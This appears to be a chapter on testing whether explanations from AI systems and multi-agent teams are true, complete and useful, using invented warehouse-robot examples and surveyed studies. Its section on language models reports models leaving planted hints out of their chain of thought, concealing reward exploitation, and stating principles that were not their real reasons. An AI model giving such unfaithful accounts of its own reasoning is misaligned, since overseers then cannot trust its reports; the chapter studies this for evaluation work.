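To find out whether an explanation is true, someone has to compare it with the system, because reading it closely is not enough. How hard the comparison is depends on where the explanation came from.

### Where the explanation comes from

An explainer can take an explanation from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what that part did. For example, E3 in the invented corridor case could come from the robots' scoring code with two numbers filled in. This guarantees that the factors in the explanation were part of the calculation, but the explainer may still have picked the wrong ones. One agent's log may also lack information the evaluator needs. Robot A's log records that B sent a score of 3, and anyone who knows the rule can infer that B had a low battery and a parcel of urgency 1, since no other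 combination gives 3. If B had sent a 2, it could have had either an urgent parcel and a good battery or a trivial parcel and a low battery, and the evaluator would need B's log too to tell which.

An explanation can also come from a proxy model, which has to match the system. Winikoff and colleagues suggest deriving the proxy systematically from the system, then testing whether its explanations give the system's real reasons. Rosenfeld's *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeats a dilemma from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. If the proxy uses a different logic from the system, it is unclear what anyone learns by evaluating its explanations. If it uses the same logic, the designers could run the proxy and discard the opaque system. The dilemma is serious for someone certifying that a system is safe, but less so for a warehouse worker, who may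 be well served by a rule that is nearly always right.

A language model can also write an explanation of its own behaviour. The same network produces the decision and the explanation, but nothing in the procedure forces the two to match, so an evaluator can judge whether the explanation is true only by testing it.

### Changing the cited cause

The counterfactual test checks what an explanation claims about one event:

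1. Check the stated facts against the logs.
2. Restore the situation in a simulator and change only the cited cause.
3. Run the system again and see whether the behaviour changes.

E1 fails the first step because B's parcel had urgency 1 and A's had urgency 2. It also fails the rest of the test. If the evaluator lowers B's urgency to 0, B scores 2, ties with A and still passes first. Raising it to 2 only increases B's lead. A waits in every case, so the urgency of B's parcel was not the reason. E2 passes because B scores 1 if the evaluator gives it a good battery, and A then goes first. E3, which cites the two scores, passes because any change that takes B's score below 2 lets A through.

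A negative result needs more care than a positive one. Suppose that in another meeting A has a good battery and a parcel of urgency 1, while B has a low battery and a parcel of urgency 2. B wins by 4 to 1. Either giving B a good battery or lowering its parcel's urgency to 0 would reduce its score to 2, so B would still pass first. An evaluator who changed one factor at a time would conclude that neither the battery nor the parcel mattered, but changing both would reduce B's score to 0 and let A go first. When a cited cause fails the test, it is therefore worth changing it together with other factors before rejecting the explanation.

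Other agents can also react to the change. A robot with a good battery might skip the charging station, reach the corridor a minute earlier and never meet A. The evaluator can hold everything else fixed, which tests the scoring rule, or let the whole warehouse run, which shows what would have happened. Both methods are legitimate, but their results can differ, so she has to report which she used. If the agents choose partly at random, she also has to repeat each version many times and compare how often A waits. For cases where she cannot rerun the system, Winikoff and colleagues mention debugging probes, which record intermediate values inside it.

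### Comparing decisions over all the situations

An explanation often implies a general rule, and the counterfactual test checks very little of that rule. The fidelity test checks it across many situations:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{situations in which the rule and the system decide alike}}{\text{situations compared}}$$

The evaluator first has to turn each explanation into a rule. E1 becomes "the more urgent parcel passes, and B passes on a tie". E2 becomes "a low battery passes before a good one, then the more urgent parcel passes, and B passes on a tie". E3 is already a rule. The invented corridor case has only 36 combinations of urgency and battery, so she can check the rules on all of them.

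| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does changing the cited cause let A go first? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement over all 36 combinations | 28 (78%) | 35 (97%) | 36 (100%) |
| Agreement in the 18 where the batteries differ | 10 (56%) | 17 (94%) | 18 (100%) |
| Agreement if each battery is low one time in ten | 92% | 99% | 100% |

E1 scores 78% but is false of the event it is supposed to explain. That event is one of its eight failures, because a rule about urgency would have sent A first. E1 does well elsewhere because the batteries are in the same state in half of the combinations, and urgency decides those. The 78% is also less impressive than it looks, since a rule that always sent B first, whatever the parcels and batteries, would agree with the robots in 22 combinations, or 61%.

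E2 fails only when A has a low battery and a parcel of urgency 0, while B has a good battery and a parcel of urgency 2. Both score 2 and B passes first on the tie, but E2 implies that A would go first. E2 is therefore right about the cause of the event it explains but slightly wrong about the rule, so an evaluator needs both tests.

The score also depends on how the evaluator treats ties and which mix of situations she tests. E1 does not mention ties, and if she had assumed that A passes when the parcels are equally urgent, E1 would have scored 61% rather than 78%. If batteries had been low in only one case in ten, E1 would have scored 92%, although the explanation would have been no truer.

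Most systems have too many possible situations to check them all. A random sample gives an estimate of fidelity, but an evaluator choosing between two explanations can learn more from the situations where the explanations disagree. The rules for E1 and E2 disagree in only nine combinations, and E2 is right in eight of them.

### Rosenfeld's measure of the performance gap

Rosenfeld proposes a different objective measure, D, which is the gap in performance between the system and the logic of its explanation. In practice he compares an opaque model with the best transparent model available:

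$$D = P_b - P_t$$

where $P_b$ is the performance of the opaque ("black box") model and $P_t$ that of the transparent one. In his example, an opaque program detects cancer with 99.5% accuracy and a transparent one with 95.5%, so D is 0.04. A designer who thinks transparency is worth two points of accuracy should keep the opaque program, and one who thinks it is worth five should switch.

D resembles an earlier measure of disagreement by Lakkaraju and colleagues, but it compares overall performance instead of individual decisions. Two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so a D of zero does not mean that they are equivalent, as Rosenfeld says it does. Suppose two programs each misread 5 scans in 1,000. Both are 99.5% accurate and D is zero, but if they misread different scans, they disagree about 10 of them.

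When there are only two possible decisions, the error rates limit how often the models can disagree. If the rates are $e_b$ and $e_t$, and together they do not exceed 1, then

$$|e_b - e_t| \;\le\; \text{disagreement} \;\le\; e_b + e_t$$

The left-hand side is the size of D. A large D therefore proves that the explanation's logic differs from the system's, but a D of zero proves very little, because two models that are each right 75% of the time could have a D of zero and still disagree on half of all cases. D is quite informative in Rosenfeld's own example, where the two programs must disagree on between 4% and 5% of patients.

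Even small disagreements between a program and the transparent model used to explain it can matter. Rosenfeld considers a program whose missed cancers are all in patients from one ethnic minority. A transparent model with the same accuracy might make its few mistakes on unrelated patients, and an auditor who relied on it to explain the program would find no bias.

His practical advice holds despite this objection. If a transparent model performs as well as an opaque one, designers should use the transparent one, because its explanations will then describe the system that is running. But the transparent model cannot explain decisions the opaque one has already made. D also requires a standard of correct performance. The invented corridor case does not specify which robot should pass, so an evaluator could calculate fidelity but not D.

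### Whether language models mention what influenced them

An agent built on a language model can explain itself fluently in its chain of thought (the step-by-step text it writes before answering) or in its answer. The best-known test of these explanations reverses the counterfactual test. The experimenter plants a real cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

An evaluator asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keeps only the cases in which the model switched to that answer. The evaluator or another judge then reads the chain of thought in each case to see whether it mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

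Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their results Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the rate as less than 20%, without separating the models. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. That result may matter most for agents that learn by trial and reward.

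Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given this answer before, and an answer key obtained without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

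These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. He suggests that the difference comes from the wording of the hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A rate from one study is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do with other hints.

The choice of judge also greatly changed Young's results. His main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His other method accepted any chain of thought that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

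| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. That is true with one judge, but with the other, the professor's opinion is the hint the models mention most. He also writes that the ranking of the models is stable across judges, but in his own figures Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth.

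An explainee who sees only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the chains of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answers in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this gap suppression, which may be too strong, since he had told the models to select exactly one answer and a very short reply has little room for reasons.

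Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave better without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models on standard questions with no hints. A model's explanations are suspect if it gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. At least one of the explanations must be wrong, and the change in reasoning suggests that something else produced the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on this test but were not entirely faithful.

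### Whether leaving out an influence makes an explanation false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A network's computation combines a huge number of small influences, and any short verbal explanation has to omit most of them. They repeated the hint test on three small models, found that it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful, and then examined those chains in other ways.

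In the first check, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had affected it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. Another check made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. By that standard, at least half of one model's testable chains contained a step that mattered.

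The filler test probably overstates how much models depend on their reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of language models that choose between acting and abstaining, found that disrupting the format of the reasoning changes behaviour, whatever the reasoning contains. The content still had a modest but reliable effect when partial reasoning was compared with neutral filler, both of which disrupted the format. Some of the answers that changed in Zaman and Srivastava's test may therefore have changed only because replacing the reasoning with three dots disrupted the format.

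They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter gives the model the question without the hint, together with reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. For the professor's hint, this reasoning made all three models more likely to give the hinted answer, even though it never mentioned the professor. So the reasoning affected the answer and didn't only justify it afterwards.

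But an explanation can be true without affecting the decision. E3 describes the invented robots exactly, although they never read it. A chain of thought can also influence a model's answer while leaving out what first led the model towards that answer. The filler and indirect-effect tests show whether the text affects the decision, not whether it describes the decision correctly.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cause is not the same as stating a false one. But the omitted hint matters, because the test keeps only cases in which it changed the answer. Someone who asks "Why C rather than A?" and gets an explanation of the chemistry that doesn't mention the professor will draw a false conclusion about the cause, even if every sentence is correct. The hint test is a fairly good measure of whether an explanation includes a decisive influence, but it doesn't measure whether the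 rest of the explanation is true.

A further argument in their paper is weaker. When they sampled many chains of thought for each question, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, but stayed below half for the other two. They take this rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete. However, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of independent attempts would also reach 89% in 16 attempts, and the recipient normally gets one explanation. Their judge was also poor. It agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. Their conclusions held, though, when they repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint.

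### Finding the steps that made a difference

An evaluator with a long chain of thought may want to know which parts of it affected the outcome. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for mathematics problems. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The importance of a step is the difference that it makes to this share:

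$$\text{importance} = \text{share after the step} - \text{share before it}$$

In one solution, two sentences in which the model suspected an error looked almost the same. One made no difference, but the other led the model to find a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%. Such steps are rare. In a small model without extended reasoning, only 1.8% of steps changed the share by more than ten percentage points with reasonable certainty.

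Other language models could not reliably pick out these steps from the text. On the main set of problems, the best untrained judge scored only one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models that Du and colleagues trained for the task reached about half the highest possible score on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% of it on correct solutions. Part of the success with wrong answers may come from an easy clue, because a small model often makes up its wrong answer in the last step.

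A logically necessary step can still score zero on this measure if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent in its place, so a score of zero doesn't mean the step is false or pointless. The main result for evaluators is that neither they nor a language model can safely guess from the wording which step decided the outcome.

Du and colleagues also added a misleading hint to 100 moral dilemmas. The share of the model's responses containing at least one step that made a difference fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, and the model followed the hint 95% of the time. In most cases, the hint seems to have determined the answer before the reasoning began.

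### Whether self-explanations help to predict a model

The results are more encouraging when the test is whether an explanation helps somebody predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions and explain them, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The similar cases came from real data and usually differed in no more than two features, such as the patient's age. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

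$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

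However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, so the stated principle could not have been the whole reason for its choice.

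*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that predictors in these tests may rely on their general knowledge and ignore the explanation. Mayne and colleagues largely avoid this by subtracting each predictor's accuracy without the explanation, but their measure can still reward a false explanation such as E1. Suppose that someone in the invented warehouse has once seen B go first and always predicts that it will do so again. She is right in 22 of the 36 combinations. After hearing E1 and following its rule, she is right in 28, a normalised gain of 6/14, or 43%, which is higher than any of the 18 models achieved. The situations and predictors are too different for a strict comparison, but the example shows that a gain in prediction cannot by itself establish that an explanation gives the real cause of an event.

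All these experiments test a model answering alone, but the hint test would be easy to adapt to a team of agents. The hint could be a message from another agent. The evaluator would send the message in some runs and not in others, keep the cases where it changed the receiver's action, and check whether the receiver's stated reason mentioned the message.

### What people's ratings can show

People can also rate whether an explanation seems accurate, whether it convinces them, and whether they trust it or the system, but these ratings can't replace the tests above. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later steps, then asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed with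 each other, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time, so an evaluator shouldn't treat agreement between raters as evidence that an explanation is true.

Features unrelated to truth also affect these judgments. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked at texts with the important words highlighted, and word length distorted how they interpreted the highlighting. They also cite Scharrer and colleagues, who found that easy scientific arguments convinced lay people more than difficult ones and led them to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge.

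Ratings are more useful when the evaluator already knows which explanations are true. She can show people a mixture of true and false explanations and compare the average ratings. If the false ones are rated as highly as the true ones, people in this setting cannot detect a false explanation, whether it is a mistake or a deliberate lie, and the system needs another safeguard. She can also give half of the raters the logs. If E1's rating drops sharply among raters who see the scores in the logs, showing the scores with every explanation would probably protect people from errors of this kind.

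The same approach works for trust. An increase in trust is welcome if the explanation is true and the system performs well, and harmful if a false explanation caused it. Averaging over all the explanations would hide this difference.

When a true explanation gets a low rating, evaluators need to ask why. A technician who marks E2 as implausible may doubt that the battery was the cause, in which case checking the logs should resolve the doubt. Or she may believe it but think that no sensible designer would let a low battery outrank an urgent parcel. In that case she objects to the scoring rule, and rewriting the explanation would not help.

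## Testing whether an explanation names the right agents

The truthfulness tests check a cause that someone has already named. When several agents act together, the evaluator also has to check whether the explanation leaves out an agent that affected the outcome or names one that didn't.

### True reports that mislead together

In another invented example, robots A and B carry parcels through a warehouse while a program, C, plans their routes. In one hour A delivers 7 parcels and B delivers 5. Without C, they would have delivered only 6 in total, because they would have kept blocking each other's way. Both robots report their deliveries correctly, but because the reports seem to account for all 12 parcels, a manager who read them might conclude that C contributed nothing.

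To find the mistake, the evaluator has to compare teams with different members, because the missing cause lies in how the agents affect one another. Checking the robots' logs would not reveal the mistake, since every line is true and neither log records what would have happened without C.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose she runs the invented warehouse with every combination of agents:

| Agents running | Parcels per hour |
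|---|---|
| A alone | 4 |
| B alone | 4 |
| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 8 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

C's contribution depends on which other agents are working. It delivers no parcels alone, but it adds 4 when it joins B and 6 when it joins A or both robots. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, gives each agent a single number, which is the value it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join.

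| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4.67** | **3.67** | **3.67** |

In general, if $v(K)$ is what a set of agents $K$ achieves and $N$ is the whole team of $n$ agents, the value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(K\cup\{i\}) - v(K)\bigr)$$

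The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $K$ join before $i$. The values always add up to the team's total, and an agent that never changes the result gets zero. C gets 3.67, as much as B, so an explanation that credits only the carriers is wrong.

Although B and C have equal values, stopping B would reduce the team's output by 2 parcels an hour, while stopping C would reduce it by 6. *Agents that Matter* (2026) defines this measure, called leave-one-out, alongside the Shapley value. Leave-one-out is more useful than the Shapley value for a manager deciding which agent most needs a backup.

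The Shapley values also predict poorly what smaller teams deliver. A's and B's values add up to 8.33, but without C the robots deliver 6 parcels. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that one number per agent can account for every combination only if the agents do not interact, so no other choice of numbers would solve this. An explainer can instead report what a set of agents contributes jointly, which *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures for teams of language models. In the invented warehouse, A and C together deliver 6 more parcels than they do separately, while A and B together deliver 2 fewer. Most people would probably learn more from those two facts than from three Shapley values.

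### The cost, and a shortcut

A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ combinations, counting the empty one. Three agents have 8 and twenty have more than a million. If the agents act partly at random, the evaluator has to run each combination many times. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) points out how much computation this takes, and that the Shapley value gives only an agent's average contribution to the overall reward.

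Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez (2022), in *Towards a more efficient computation of individual attribute and policy contribution*, save time by using what they know about a game's rules. In the game, two teams fight, each with a warrior, a mage and a priest. They wanted to know the importance of each character's policy and four attributes, such as maximum health and attack power, which made 15 items and 32,768 combinations.

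They drew a graph that links only the items that directly affect one another, then computed the Myerson value, which is the Shapley value of a game restricted to such a graph. When a combination splits into unconnected parts, its worth is the sum of the parts' worths, which may already have been calculated. For example, a warrior with no health cannot act, so there is no need to simulate how strong he is. This shortcut reduced the evaluations to about 1,000 and made the calculation 19 to 66 times faster. Only one of 240 values differed significantly from the corresponding Shapley value.

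The shortcut works only if the graph is right. Suppose the evaluator of the invented warehouse draws the graph from the message logs, in which A and B each exchange messages with C but never with each other. Without C, the two robots are unconnected in the graph, so the method assumes that they deliver 4 + 4 = 8 parcels when they really deliver 6. The Myerson values are then 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. Two robots can block a corridor without exchanging a message, so the graph misses this interference and C loses credit for preventing it.

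The results also depend on what replaces a missing agent. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez replaced a missing policy with doing nothing and a missing attribute with zero. In one set of matches, their team did nothing and lost to opponents who chose targets at random. The team still scored 96.67 because the formula gives almost 100 for a slow defeat. The three characters' maximum health received all the credit, 32.22 each. A reader who saw only those values might think the team had played well.

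Some teams stop working if an agent is missing. For these teams, *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients* offers a measure that keeps the other agents' answers fixed and compares one agent's answer with what that agent produces on average. This shows whether the agent did better than usual, but not whether the team needs it.

### Why credit is not cause

Even a correct Shapley value does not explain a particular event. If B breaks down in the invented warehouse, deliveries fall from 12 to 10. B caused the shortfall, but its Shapley value of 3.67 doesn't show this, because it is the average of what B adds to different teams, most of which never ran.

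For a single event, the evaluator can return to the counterfactual test by changing one agent's action and letting the others react. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses Shapley values to divide the effect of those reactions among the agents that reacted. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only an agent's effect on those that act after it, so no agent gets credit for decisions that others had already made. Both measures are closer to measuring causation than ordinary credit is, but they still give each agent a single number, so they have the same difficulty with interactions.

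### Finding the agent behind a failure

When a team of language-model agents fails, its developers usually want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a set of labelled failures, to test whether a language model could identify both (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 teams that were trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams. People designed the other, Magentic-One, whose five agents do jobs such as browsing the web and reading files.

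Three experts divided up the logs. For each failure, they named the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and marked any label they were unsure of. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. They discussed these until everybody agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure.

The experts were looking for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They judged this counterfactual by reading logs, without rerunning the teams. The formal definition also assumes that every later step is correct, so taken literally it would make the first mistake in any log decisive, even one that the team noticed and repaired. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the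 run continue from the corrected step, which is probably closer to what the experts had in mind.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge. It read the whole log at once, or went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, but no single method achieved both. Reading the whole log was best for agents, yet it found the right step in only 8.7% of cases, worse than the 11.6% expected from guessing. Going step by step was best for steps but found the right agent only 32% of the time. (These are plain averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the question.)

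The judges were more useful when less precision was needed. On the long logs, judges that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. The claim that the web-browsing agent causes the most failures may therefore deserve more confidence than a verdict on a single failure, although a judge that always blamed the busiest agent might have reached the same conclusion.

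### Results since then

Later methods give the judge a better-organised log. Liao and colleagues trace information backwards from the point where the failure becomes visible, then mark where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. They also look for loops in which agents keep acting without making progress. These steps produce up to four candidate errors, and a language model assesses whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure.

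Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a filter, DuoTrace, on successful runs. DuoTrace picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run and passes them, along with the steps immediately around them, to a judge. All six judges they tested improved, and the best was CORRECT, an existing method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked newer models directly.

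| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log, no answer given (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
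| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

This is a large improvement in about a year, but explanations that name an exact step are still wrong in about half of the short logs and two thirds of the long ones. Newer models asked directly do about as well as the elaborate methods, so some of those methods may mainly have compensated for weaker models.

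The scores in these rows are too close together to rank. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short and 28 long logs, about half of the benchmark. If that was the test set, Opus 4.8 correctly found only one more step than Opus 5 on the long logs. Liao and colleagues' lead of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best on long logs is a difference of two logs out of 58.

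*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) offers stronger evidence because it also uses LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. The method starts from the final result and follows hand-offs and repeated content back through the log, so the judge can skip unrelated work. In the main tests, it found the exact step about two to three percentage points more often than the best of ten rival methods, while processing at least 66% less text. Its advantage on LongRCA was statistically significant with both models tested, but could be as small as 0.28 points with one of them.

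Zheng and colleagues cite *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) as evidence that judges also do substantially better with complete records of a run. They found that a judge model's internal activity may contain information missing from its answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the decisive step from a small model's internal activity. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Only the probes learned from labelled failures, which may explain part of this gap.

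A judge can also blame the right step for the wrong reason, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores the reason separately. Another language model checks whether the reason agrees with human judgments, fits the log and explains the failure adequately, and whether the suggested correction is reasonable. Three judge models ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but their agreement does not prove that the reasons are true.

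### Failures with no single culprit

Who&When requires exactly one responsible agent for each failure. Suppose a planner asks for "last year's figures" without naming the year, and a web-browsing agent picks the wrong one. The team would have succeeded if either agent had done better. The benchmark labels the planner responsible because its step came earlier. An explanation that gave only the planner's mistake as the cause would match the label but omit the web-browsing agent's mistake.

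Loops cause a similar problem. When Liao and colleagues removed loop detection from their method, its step-level accuracy on the short logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Many of the failures therefore probably involve several agents caught in a loop together, yet the method still has to name only one of them.

Another approach is to classify the failure before deciding which agent caused it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), sorts failures into 14 kinds under three headings: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Their annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This supports using the categories in explanations, but it does not show that the annotators would have agreed on which agent was responsible. "The agents misunderstood each other" may be a safer explanation than "the browser failed",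 but a developer cannot fix much until someone finds the misunderstood message.

Developers want help with this. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who work with teams of agents, including seven developers and two experts in other fields. One, describing a loop of three agents, asked, "Which agent should get what credit for this particular task?" The interviewees' complaints also included long runs they could not interrupt and logs that took a long time to learn to read.

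The resulting tool, XAgen, turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. Users can comment on any output, and a language model judges whether each task met its goal. Eight people used XAgen and, for comparison, raw logs with a commercial monitoring tool to improve two teams of agents, one designing a web page and the other writing a literature review. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best. Several said the language model's judgments helped them see which agent was responsible.

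None of this shows that the participants found the right agent. The test had only eight participants, with 20 minutes per session. It also relied on ratings, which did not predict performance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Wang, Koh and colleagues plan to measure how quickly people find errors and how accurately they correct them. They could have measured this already, since they deliberately set up the teams to produce faulty work and so knew some of the faults in advance.

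### Explaining the individuals or the group

An explainer with perfect information about every agent still has to decide whether to describe individuals or the group. The distinction between jointly acting and aggregate groups, which Woodgate and colleagues take from O'Laughlin and Malle (2002), helps with this choice.

Agents that share a plan act jointly, so the team's intention can explain what they did. "The team searched only government websites because its plan called for official figures" is a natural explanation and may be complete. The explanation needs to single out an agent only if that agent departed from the plan or if the plan was that agent's mistake. An evaluator can check a claim about the team's intention by looking for the plan in the agents' messages or instructions, and should reject the claim if she can't find one.

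Agents without a shared plan need a different account, and it is easy to invent an intention for them. In the hypothetical corridor case, a customer whose parcels travel with robot A might be told that the robots "prefer" B's deliveries, or that A is slow. B's advantage comes from the tie rule, so reversing that rule would test both explanations. The delays would move to B's parcels even though neither robot had changed, so the customer's explanation should be about the rule. If A's parcels still arrived late after the change, the evaluator would have reason to look for a fault in A.

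## Testing whether the receiver understands

An explanation can name the true cause and the right agents without helping the person who receives it understand. To find out whether it helped, an evaluator gives that person a task that requires understanding and compares the results with those of people who did the task without the explanation. This applies the test of usefulness that Woodgate and colleagues propose.

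*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects such tasks for agents that learn by trial and reward. It describes what each task measures and how it can go wrong, but reports no experiment of its own. In its examples, the explainee has to understand a soldier that protects a farmer from skeletons in a small game world.

### Tasks that require understanding

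The simplest task is to predict the agent's next action. The evaluator shows the explainee a situation and asks her to pick from a list of actions, such as going north or attacking. The answers are easy to mark, but some correct ones will be guesses. In the invented corridor case, a worker who always answers "B" is right 61% of the time. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation.

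The calculated guessing rate isn't a sufficient baseline, because people given random explanations can beat it. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to pick the more accurate model, and those who received random explanations were right 54.8% of the time. An evaluator who assumed a 50% baseline would have credited the other explanations with almost five percentage points that random ones also produced.

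A receiver can also answer correctly from memory, without understanding the explanation. Any receiver that has heard E1, E2 or E3 knows that robot A waited, so asking about that meeting again does not test understanding. The evaluator should ask about new situations that differ from the old ones in a way that is relevant to the agent's decision.

If the soldier announces that it will go north, asking the explainee to predict its next action only tests whether she heard the announcement. Gyevnar and Towers point out that the prediction task therefore excludes explanations that state the next action, although some users need exactly those. They also doubt that single actions reveal much about an agent that takes thousands of them. For such agents, the evaluator can train several versions with different goals, such as protecting the farmer or only killing skeletons, and ask the explainee which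 one she is watching. Predicting the agent's next intermediate goal would often be more useful, but researchers have no agreed way to establish what that goal is.

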